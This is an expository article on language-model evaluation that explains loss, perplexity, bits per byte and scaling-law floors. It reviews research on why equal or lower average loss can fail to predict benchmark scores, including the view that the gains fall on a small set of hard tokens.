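# Why lower average language-model loss does not always mean better task scores, and whether the gains lie in hard-to-predict text

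## What average loss measures and how task scores are computed

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of writing. At each point the model predicts what comes next, and training adjusts it to give more probability to what the writer actually wrote. The average loss is a single number that summarises how far the predictions fall short. Developers use it to monitor training, choose between designs and plan larger models. They also test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and report a task score, usually the percentage of correct answers.

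Loss and task scores mostly improve together. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark results against loss for models of several sizes, trained under several data strategies, and they all fell on one curve. But other researchers have found models with the same loss and different scores, and models whose scores kept rising after their loss stopped falling. Explaining these cases requires looking closely at how loss and task scores are each computed.

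### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that one pass over a text yields such a prediction at every position, so measuring loss takes little compute.

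The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and one in a thousand costs 6.9. Here is a short sentence with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
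| capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 14.62 nats. Dividing by seven tokens gives an average loss, also called mean cross-entropy, of 2.09 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of average loss, here about 8.1. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among about eight tokens. Most of the total loss comes from "capital" and "France", where many other words were also plausible. "Paris", the only token that tests knowledge of geography, contributes about 2 per cent.

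Developers normally measure the loss on a validation set, text held out from training, since a model can memorise passages it was trained on.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Suppose a second tokenizer cuts "capital" and "France" into two pieces each, so the sentence has nine tokens. If a model using it gave the whole sentence the same probability as before, the total loss would still be 14.62 nats, but the average would drop to 1.62 nats per token without any improvement in prediction.

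The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. As *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts it, the amount of information in a test set is the same however one segments it. The usual denominator is the byte, the unit of computer storage that holds one plain English letter, space or punctuation mark. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (average loss in nats / ln 2)

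The example sentence has 31 bytes and comes out at 0.68 bits per byte under either tokenizer.

Converting loss to bits per byte does not remove every effect of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated bits per byte for untrained models that gave every vocabulary entry the same probability. The result still varied with vocabulary size, and on English web text it was lowest at about 24,000 entries. A vocabulary built from frequent strings favours common text even before training starts. Bits per byte is therefore a fair measure of how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text, but it does not isolate the model's contribution, so comparisons that keep the tokenizer fixed are safer.

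### The loss floor, and why the curve goes flat

No model can bring the loss on ordinary text to zero, because writers have real choices about what to put next. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this as an exact identity:

average loss = entropy of the text + the model's removable error

Entropy here means the lowest possible average loss, which is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation. The removable error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones (formally, an average Kullback–Leibler divergence), and it is zero only when the two match.

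Researchers can't compute the floor for natural language directly, but they can for artificial text when they know the rules that generated it. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used three such data sets, with floors of 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats. Its models filled in a hidden token instead of predicting the next one, but the loss has the same form.

For natural text, researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the usual scaling law as

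L(a) = k a^(−α) + E

where a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, k and α are fitted constants, and E is the floor. Every doubling of a divides the excess over E by the same factor, 2^α. The proportional progress is steady, but each doubling costs twice as much as the last and removes a smaller absolute amount.

On an ordinary chart, the loss curve appears to plateau. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) fits the validation loss of a Tamil-first model with L(s) = 2.25 + 54.1 s^(−0.5), where s is the number of training steps. By that formula, the loss falls by 0.29 nats between steps 3,000 and 6,000, but by only 0.017 between steps 27,000 and 30,000. At step 30,000 the curve looks nearly level, though it is still 0.31 nats above its fitted floor of 2.25. In a later stage of training, the loss on the same validation documents fell below that floor, to 1.90. A fitted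 E may therefore describe only one phase of one run and be a poor estimate of the entropy of language.

Larger studies face a similar uncertainty. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, used separate terms for model size N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It interpreted E as the entropy of natural text and estimated it at 1.69 nats. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from a published chart, refitted the formula and got 1.82. Their fit implies that going from 10 billion to 20 billion training tokens lowers loss by about 0.10 nats, while going from 1 trillion to 2 trillion lowers it by about 0.02, despite adding a hundred times as much text. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how weakly such data can constrain the curve. On one artificial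 data set, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible fit gave estimates about 75-fold apart for the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute, E dominates the formula and all training configurations come out equally good. Very large models should therefore have nearly equal losses, whether or not they are equally useful.

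### Average loss as a weighted sum

A validation set is a mixture. The one *Byte Language Models* takes over from OLMo 3, an openly released model, has 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, academic papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Any subset of its tokens chosen by a stated rule is a slice. If the slices do not overlap and together cover the whole set, then

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

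where Lᵢ is the average loss on slice i and wᵢ is that slice's share of the tokens. The change in L between two models is the same weighted sum of the changes in each slice, so a large gain on a small slice barely shows, and a gain on one slice can cancel a loss on another.

The weights depend on choices made by whoever assembled the set. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, built a benchmark of 546 domains, such as individual subreddits and programming languages, and aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each. They note that ordinary perplexity weights each domain by the number of tokens sampled from it, and that an average giving each domain equal weight can look quite different. Loss can also be broken down by vocabulary entry instead of by source. When they did this, 5 per cent of the entries accounted for roughly half the total loss. These entries had a low loss per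 occurrence but occurred very often.

Some developers now routinely compare models on separate slices of text. Marin, an open model-building project, describes a tool for this in *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for its evaluation code. The tool assigns each token's loss to the bytes it covers and reports the difference between two models' losses on each slice in bits per byte.

### How benchmarks score a model

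Many benchmarks are multiple choice. In the standard method, the evaluation software appends each possible answer to the question, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and picks the answer with the highest total. Schaeffer and Koyejo give an example from a school science test, which asks whether safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves or a lead apron keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. In answer-text scoring, the prompt has only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of the four phrases. In option-letter scoring, the prompt also lists the phrases under the letters A to D, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters.

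Long answers tend to have lower total probability because they have more tokens, so the software often divides by length. Such details can change a model's score substantially without any change in the model or its average loss. Biderman and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B on the harder part of the same science benchmark, and it scored 56.7 per cent with answer text and 81.3 per cent with option letters. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2 per cent with answer text to 25.9 per cent with option letters, which is about what guessing would achieve.

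In a second method, the model generates an answer. At each step, the software either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, then appends it to the text. The software then uses a pattern-matching rule to extract the final answer and compares it with the reference. For programming tasks, it runs the generated program against a set of tests. Biderman and colleagues warn that extraction rules can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

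Evaluators can also sample several answers to each question and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. The same predictions can score very differently depending on k. If each sample is independently right with probability 0.01, pass@1 is 1 per cent and pass@100 is about 63 per cent.

A linear probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a model's internal features, the lists of numbers the model computes from the text to make its predictions. The researcher trains the classifier for a task, such as recognising the grammatical role of a word, and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning also trains the model's own parameters.

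Scores based on the most likely option, generation or repeated sampling depend only on the model's predictions, so two models that gave identical probabilities to every continuation would get the same scores, apart from chance in the sampling. Scores from linear probes and fine-tuning also depend on how the model arrives at its predictions. Liu and colleagues found that models with nearly identical, correct predictions can have features that differ in usefulness. Two models can also have the same average loss while disagreeing on nearly every token, so equal average loss is a much weaker condition than identical predictions.

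### The puzzle

Three situations are easy to run together, and they need different explanations.

Task scores can rise while average loss stays flat. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on artificial text until its loss was close to the known minimum, and linear-probe accuracy kept improving with further training. On natural text, a flat curve is weaker evidence that the loss has stopped falling, because it may still be falling too slowly to notice.

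Models with similar loss can get different task scores. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines models trained with different strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and then fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning tasks. In three of five groups, some models with similar loss before fine-tuning performed differently after it.

Finally, the model with lower loss sometimes scores worse, as in three of the five groups in the weight-decay experiments. This can also happen within a single training run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows checkpoints (saved copies) of the small model Pythia 160M on the task of choosing which of two people a sentence refers to. From step 1,000 to step 5,000, average loss fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80 nats, while accuracy dropped below chance and then recovered. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*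 (2025) reports the opposite pattern in some next-token models, whose validation loss rose while their benchmark scores kept improving. The gap between the correct and wrong options was still widening, and multiple-choice accuracy depends on that gap.

This last situation is the hardest to reconcile with a simple link between loss and score, because it could not occur if lower loss always meant a higher score. Some apparent cases will be noise. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50 per cent a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

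Researchers have offered five main explanations:

- Average loss is enough to predict scores as long as the data, tokenizer and other conditions stay fixed, and the exceptions come from changing them.
- The gains that matter for tasks fall on a small, hard-to-predict part of the text, which has little weight in the average.
- The training procedure affects what a model can do in ways that its loss does not capture.
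- Developers measure the loss on the wrong text, so it misses the knowledge and skills the tasks require.
- Task scores depend on properties of the predictions, such as the ranking of possible answers, that no average over tokens can determine.

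## The view that average loss is enough

The first explanation is that average loss determines task scores among models with the same training text, tokenizer and design. On this view, a large model trained briefly and a small model trained for longer will score the same if they reach the same loss. Model size and the amount of data affect scores only by changing the loss.

If average loss were enough to predict task scores, developers could forecast a large model's loss from small, cheap models and use it to estimate the large model's scores before paying to train it.

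### Equal loss, equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the classic statement of this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They point out that average loss might not have been enough to predict task scores. A model's score on a question depends on its loss on the right answer, but average loss also covers all the other text, and some documents are much harder to predict than others. The test questions may also be unlike anything in the training text, in which case a model's size could affect its score separately from its loss.

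To find out, they trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and the same architecture, which was similar to that of Meta's LLaMA models. They tested the models on 12 tasks, six in each language, covering factual questions, choosing a sensible continuation, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

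In one experiment, Du and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens each. For each task, they plotted the models' final scores against their final losses. Models of different sizes fell largely on the same curve, so at equal loss they had about equal scores. However, all 28 models stayed close to chance on four of the tasks: the examination benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese translation. Equal scores on those four tasks show only that none of the models could do them.

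The other experiment reached lower losses. It covered three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint tested about every 43 billion tokens. Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. Scores on the four hard tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then rose gradually. The rise began at about the same loss for all three models.

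Du and colleagues also report rank correlations between loss and score, where −1 means that every fall in loss comes with a rise in score. The correlation was −0.996 for the factual questions of TriviaQA and −0.804 for MMLU, where scores stayed at chance for a long stretch. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because loss and scores both tend to improve during training and would correlate even if neither determined the other. The overlap between models of different sizes is stronger evidence. Du and colleagues judged it from their charts, where they could not distinguish the points for different models.

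Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, reading the numbers off published charts. Most points again fell on one curve. The exception was the largest model early in its training, which scored worse than smaller models at the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the charts may be responsible, but they could not test this without the model checkpoints.

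### Loss thresholds

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Du and colleagues propose defining it by loss instead: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If chance performance counts as zero, the score is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls.

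This explains why abilities seem to depend on size. With the amount of data fixed, loss follows L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, E is the loss floor, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The loss therefore passes the threshold once

N ≥ N₀ (η − E)^(−1/α)

A threshold close to the floor requires a very large model. With α at 0.34, the value estimated for Chinchilla, halving the gap between the threshold and the floor makes the required model almost eight times larger.

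Critics had argued that sudden abilities are an artefact of scoring. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so a model could steadily raise the probability of the correct option without any change in its accuracy. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve before the threshold. But giving each of four options a probability of one quarter is enough to score 0.75, and the models did no better than that until the threshold. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore did not produce the flat stretch, at least on these two benchmarks.

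The value of 2.2 applies only to this set of models. Du and colleagues note that loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so the same threshold could fall at a different loss for another developer's models.

### Converting loss into an error rate

Du and colleagues compared curves by eye. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted a formula and used it to make predictions. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public data sets: C4, a filtered collection of English web pages; RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data; and RefinedWeb, another web collection. For each model they measured the loss on held-out text from C4 and the average error, the percentage of wrong answers averaged over 17 tasks. The two were related by

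average error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted separately for each training set. When loss is very high, the error is close to ε. As loss falls, the error falls faster and faster.

The appendix to the longer 2024 version of *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* gives the constants. For models trained on RedPajama, a loss of 2.5 nats converts as follows:

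average error = 0.857 − 2.21 × exp(−0.715 × 2.5) = 0.857 − 2.21 × 0.167 = 0.487

Such a model should get about 49 per cent of the answers wrong, compared with 60 per cent at a loss of 3.0. Reducing the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 removes 1.9 percentage points of error, and reducing it from 2.5 to 2.4 removes 2.7. Later reductions require far more computation, but by this formula each tenth of a nat removes more error.

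Gadre and colleagues combined this formula with a second one, which predicts loss from model size and training tokens. They fitted the error formula to six models, then forecast the error of models that took 20 times as much computation to train. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, the published constants give a loss of about 2.46 and an error of about 48 per cent. The forecast was off by 0.05 per cent of the true value, or a few hundredths of a percentage point. For a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens, it was off by 3.6 per cent of the true value, or a little under two percentage points.

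The first of these figures is partly luck. The same forecast was off by 2.9 per cent for the model trained on RefinedWeb. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the six models used to fit the forecast, the error for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent.

The formula also works only for averages across tasks, not for single tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the forecast error rate was off by 26 per cent for the RedPajama model and by about 80 per cent for the other two. Du and colleagues make a stronger claim, since they found that models with equal loss had equal scores on each task.

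Gadre and colleagues did not find thresholds like MMLU's, but their main analysis was unlikely to show them because it included only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. This excluded most of the hard tasks. Their forecast of the average score across all 46 available tasks, including MMLU, was still accurate to within 3 per cent, but an average over that many tasks can hide thresholds in a few of them.

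### Lowering the loss by other means

In both studies, loss fell mainly because the models were larger or saw more text. Three newer studies changed loss in other ways, which makes them a harder test of the view that average loss is enough. All three deal with the growing shortage of new text, which forces developers to train on the same text repeatedly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. With standard settings, models began to memorise the text and their validation loss rose. Much stronger weight decay, up to 30 times the usual setting, prevented this, and the loss then fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats. Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, had a lower estimated limit of 3.34 nats,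 or 3.27 with settings chosen for ensembling.

Kim and colleagues had designed these methods to lower validation loss, and the methods also improved benchmark scores. Their best ensemble outperformed their best model without the stronger weight decay by 9 per cent on average over three sets of questions on science and everyday physics (PIQA, SciQ and ARC Easy). This supports the view under conditions that Du and colleagues had not tested, since the gain came from changing the training method. But the models compared had clearly different losses, so the result does not show whether two methods that reach the same loss would score equally.

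In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on just 75 million tokens, repeated many times. To slow memorisation, they changed the training in three ways: replacing some tokens with random ones, having the model predict the text from right to left, and sometimes having it predict a token further ahead than the next one. At test time, every model predicted the next token of unaltered text from left to right. The table lists eight models in order of loss, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

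| Training method | Validation loss (nats) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% random tokens, right-to-left and further-ahead | 3.792 | 42.9 |
| Right-to-left and further-ahead | 3.824 | 42.1 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5 |
| Further-ahead | 3.870 | 43.3 |
| 15% random tokens and right-to-left | 3.884 | 41.2 |
| 15% random tokens and further-ahead | 3.909 | 41.2 |
| Right-to-left | 3.910 | 42.5 |
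| No alteration | 4.000 | 41.0 |

All seven altered methods had lower loss and higher mean accuracy than the unaltered one. Among the seven, however, lower loss only weakly predicted higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. The method with the lowest loss ranked second in mean accuracy, and the most accurate method had the fourth-lowest loss.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor ranking to noise, and the details support this explanation. Guessing would score 40 per cent on average, so even the best model was only 3.3 points above chance. One of the five benchmarks, COPA, has only 100 questions, which gives each score on it a standard error of about five points. COPA alone accounts for 2.0 of the 2.3 points that separate the most accurate model from the unaltered one. On another benchmark, PIQA, the unaltered model beat six of the seven others. The noise also weakens the favourable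 result, because an advantage of 0.2 points over the unaltered model means very little.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, moved the loss in the other direction by repeating training data. They compared ordinary (dense) models with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed while reducing the amount of distinct text and making more passes over it. Both designs got worse with repetition, but the mixture-of-experts models did so faster. The table shows results for their smallest models, which use about 80 million parameters per token, averaged over five runs. Task loss is the loss on benchmark questions instead of ordinary text.

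| Model | Passes over the text | Training loss | Validation loss | Task loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 | 1.78 | 28 |
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 | 1.93 | 28 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 | 2.63 | 26 |
| Mixture of experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 | 3.11 | 28 |

Validation loss ranks the four models in the same order as task loss does, even though they differ in architecture and data. But the models with the best and worst validation loss both had an accuracy of 28 per cent, because nearly all the benchmarks were too hard for models of this size. Even at a billion active parameters, accuracy rose clearly above chance only on HellaSwag. The study therefore supports a link between validation loss and task loss, but cannot test the further link to accuracy.

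It also shows that the choice between training loss and held-out loss matters. The model with the lowest training loss had the highest task loss because it had partly memorised its training text. Du and colleagues used training loss in their charts, which works while most of the text is new to the model. When the text is heavily repeated, only held-out loss is suitable.

### Scores that rise while loss looks flat

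On this view, thresholds can explain why scores improve after the loss seems to have stopped falling. Suppose that over a long stretch late in training the loss falls only from 2.21 to 2.19, and a task has its threshold at 2.20. The score stays at chance until the loss reaches 2.20, then begins to rise. Loss still determines the score, but the drop is too small to see on a chart of the loss curve.

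This can explain why a score starts to rise, but not why it would rise a lot. On the RedPajama curve, lowering the loss by 0.02 nats from 2.5 reduces average error by about half a percentage point, and a ten-point improvement requires lowering the loss by about a third of a nat. Du and colleagues also found that scores rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. For scores to improve a lot while loss fell only a tiny amount, the curve would need to be much steeper.

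The explanation also applies only while the loss is still falling. It therefore does not cover Liu and colleagues' experiment on artificial text, in which a model's features kept improving after its loss had come close to the known minimum.

### What would refute it

The most direct refutation would be two models with the same training text, tokenizer, design and average loss, one of which reliably scores higher. The losses would have to match closely. On the RedPajama curve, at a loss of about 2.5, a gap of 0.05 nats corresponds to 1.3 points of average error, enough to be mistaken for a difference that loss does not explain. The benchmarks would also need enough questions to rule out chance, and most of the small-scale studies have too few. Finding that large and small models pass a threshold at clearly different losses would also count against the view.

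A training run in which loss and score rise together or fall together would also count against this view, because the text, tokenizer and model design stay the same within a run. In one of the two such cases already described, Pythia 160M temporarily got worse at identifying people in sentences while its loss fell. A defender can reply that this is a single task and that the claim holds for averages over many tasks. The other case, the next-token models whose validation loss rose while their benchmark scores improved, is harder to dismiss.

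Many other comparisons fall outside the view's conditions and so cannot refute it. They include comparisons of models with different tokenizers, and of models further trained to follow instructions, which Du and colleagues note can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Their experiments also did not vary the training algorithm, so the view in its original form does not cover models trained with different optimizers or different weight decay. These limits exclude many counterexamples, but they also make the view much less useful to developers, who often want to choose between training methods or data sets, where equal loss no longer guarantees equal scores.

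The task error at a given loss depends heavily on the training text. At a loss of 2.5 on C4, the constants published by Gadre and colleagues imply an average error of 49 per cent for models trained on RedPajama and 54 per cent for models trained on C4 itself. Training on C4 makes a model better at predicting C4 without an equal benefit on the tasks. At 6.9 billion parameters, the C4 model should have a loss about 0.17 nats lower than the RedPajama model, yet both should get about 48 per cent of answers wrong. Gadre and colleagues therefore warn against comparing models trained on different data by a single loss measurement, and recommend fitting a separate curve for each training set.

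## The view that the gains fall on a small, hard part of the text

The second explanation uses the same validation text but considers the loss on different kinds of tokens separately. Many tokens in ordinary writing are easy to predict, and others are impossible to predict however good the model is. After enough training, a model has little left to gain on either kind. The tokens it can still learn to predict are a minority, and on this view they are the ones that tasks depend on.

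### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A model learns the common patterns of a language early, and soon predicts most tokens about as well as any model could.
2. Most of the loss that further training can remove therefore lies on a minority of tokens.
3. Predicting those tokens takes the same abilities as answering benchmark questions, such as recalling a fact, keeping track of a story or doing a sum.
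4. Further training can therefore raise scores a lot while average loss falls only a little.

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gave a well-known version of this argument, concluding that "the last bits are deepest". It measures loss in bits per character. A model that guesses at random among the 256 possible bytes has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, whole sentences begin to make sense. The abilities that remain reduce the loss by much less. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss of one bit on the pronoun, while a model that always expects "she" has none. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is 0.014 bits per character.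 Branwen estimates that an error such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling the same character alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

This shows that an important ability can have very little weight in the average, but not that real models spend their late training acquiring such abilities. Branwen raised the same doubt, suggesting that a model might need more text than exists to learn them, or might keep learning surface facts instead.

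Jason Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models* treats overall loss as a weighted average of the losses on a huge number of small tasks, including grammar, translation and arithmetic. Wei argues that if the loss falls from 4 to 3, the tasks probably don't all improve equally. The model's grammar may already have been perfect at a loss of 4, in which case the improvement comes from other tasks, perhaps mathematics.

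Some researchers have drawn practical conclusions from the same idea. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that validation loss predicts scores poorly, partly because "averaging token-level losses obscures signal". Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, object to training on all tokens equally. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, an online essay, tentatively suggests that human brains may be at a point where tiny differences in loss correspond to large differences in the tasks a person can do.

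### Two worked examples

Suppose that 3 per cent of the tokens in a validation set have an average loss of 4.0 nats, and that training lowers this to 3.0. The model now typically gives these tokens about 2.7 times as much probability as before. If nothing else changes, average loss over the whole set falls by

0.03 × (4.0 − 3.0) = 0.03 nats

A rise of 0.031 nats on the other 97 per cent would cancel this. It corresponds to a typical token's probability falling from, say, 0.70 to 0.68.

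The argument depends on this cancellation more than its supporters usually acknowledge. If loss on the other 97 per cent of tokens did not change, average loss would fall whenever loss on the minority fell, and it would still rank every model correctly. Concentrated gains would then explain why a loss curve looks flat while scores rise, but not why two models with equal average loss score differently, because those models would also have equal loss on the minority. The argument can explain such pairs, or a model with lower average loss and worse scores, only if loss on most tokens moves in the opposite direction to loss on the minority.

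The second example concerns the answer to a question. Suppose it contains ten decisive tokens, meaning tokens that must all be right for the answer to be right, and that the model samples each one correctly with probability 0.80. Further training raises this to 0.90. The chance of a correct answer goes from

0.80¹⁰ = 0.107 to 0.90¹⁰ = 0.349

or from 10.7 to 34.9 per cent. The loss on each decisive token falls from 0.223 to 0.105 nats. If such tokens make up 1 per cent of the validation text and nothing else changes, average loss falls by about 0.0012 nats. On the RedPajama curve, at a loss of 2.5, a fall of that size corresponds to only about 0.03 percentage points of average error.

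Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence: the chance of getting each token right must stay the same whatever happened at the others. If the model instead got either all ten right or all ten wrong, the success rate would rise only from 80 to 90 per cent. Real errors fall somewhere in between. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticise the same assumption in a familiar argument that long outputs are bound to fail, since a 1 per cent error rate per token would leave only 37 per cent of 100-token outputs free of errors. They point out that errors cluster, because a model that makes one consequential mistake tends to continue consistently with it, and that many small slips do no harm. They propose separate error rates for the two kinds of token:

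P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where n is the length of the output, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. If e_non is close to zero, success depends almost entirely on the k key tokens. Nobody has yet measured all three quantities together on one benchmark, as Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is a proposal and not a fitted law.

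The size of the jump also depends on how the software generates the answer. If it always takes the most likely token, a probability of 0.80 is enough for it to pick the correct token at every step, so both models answer correctly every time. The same improvement in loss also does not always produce the same improvement in score. Raising the ten probabilities from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers loss by 0.18 nats per decisive token, more than in the example, but raises the success rate only from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

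*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar delay when models learn facts. To predict a fact correctly, a model must have learned about the tokens in both the wording that expresses the relation and the subject's name. These occur at different frequencies, so the model learns them at different speeds. During a plateau, it relies mostly on the common wording. Its knowledge of the subjects is already growing, but accuracy rises only later, and then sharply.

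In a long enough text, a decisive token barely affects the average loss, even when the model gets it badly wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this with pairs of sequences that a model has to copy. As the sequences got longer, the model's chance of correctly continuing one sequence in the pair stayed high, while its chance of correctly continuing the other fell sharply. Yet the log-perplexities of the two sequences moved closer together.

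### Hard, learnable, rare and decisive

The decisive tokens in the second example are easy to predict. Their loss starts at 0.22 nats, far below the average of 2 or 3 nats usual for the models described so far. The example therefore supports the claim that a small part of the text can matter a great deal, but not that this part is hard to predict.

Arguments for this view tend to merge four properties: having high loss, being learnable, being rare and being decisive. A token can have any of them without the others, as these cases show:

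| Token | High loss? | Learnable? | Rare? | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour a stranger names after "my favourite colour is" | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| The answer to a sum the model cannot yet do | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| The second half of an unusual surname the text has already repeated | No | Hardly | Yes | Rarely |
| A number copied from one line of a calculation to the next | No | Hardly | Sometimes | Yes |

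A token can have high loss without giving a model anything to learn. Loss measures how surprising a token is, but a model can learn only from predictive information, which is what the earlier text reveals about what comes next. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Once a model knows the bias, its loss is 2.3 nats on each tail and 0.33 nats on the average toss, and these figures stay the same however much longer it trains. A long record of tosses contains plenty of surprise, but the bias is the only number worth learning from it. Some tokens in text are similarly unpredictable. Wei gives the example of the sentence "Jason Wei's favorite color is", which almost nobody could complete. Wei contrasts it with a multiple-choice question that requires several steps of arithmetic, where the next token is hard to predict because it takes a lot of work to derive from the text.

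In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two models, one of which began training with much smaller random parameters. They sorted validation tokens into ten groups by difficulty and found that the model with the smaller starting parameters had its largest advantage on moderately to highly difficult tokens, not on the hardest. The hardest tokens were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict.

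Whether a token is learnable also depends on the model. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers two ways loss could stop falling. Loss might approach its floor, or it might stop earlier because the remaining patterns are "too hard" for the models. In the second case, loss would stay high on tokens that are predictable in principle but these models would never learn.

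*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance* (2025) points out that errors on rare tokens carry disproportionately large penalties, although these tokens account for only a small share of the text. Rare tokens tend to be harder to predict, but context can make them easier. An unusual surname, for example, is hard to predict the first time it appears and much easier the fifth. Common tokens can also be hard to predict. Choosing the right option letter from A to D may take several steps of reasoning.

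Which tokens matter most for a correct answer depends on the task, and a token's loss is an unreliable guide to how much it matters. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the entropy of a model's predictions as it solved mathematical problems. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. It was mostly close to zero when the model wrote numbers, yet a single wrong number can ruin all the reasoning that follows. By contrast, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, and found that the small fraction of reasoning tokens with high entropy drove the improvement. The two findings are compatible because entropy can be high when a model chooses a method and low when it writes the numbers, although both must be right.

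Even when researchers know which word is pivotal, the difference in loss may not be confined to it. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ in one pivotal place. In a test of ambiguous sentences, the pivotal tokens sometimes accounted for the whole difference in perplexity. They accounted for at most half in two grammar tests, one on matching pronouns to the nouns they refer to and one on whether a noun is animate. In those two tests, a measure restricted to the pivotal tokens would have missed at least half of the difference.

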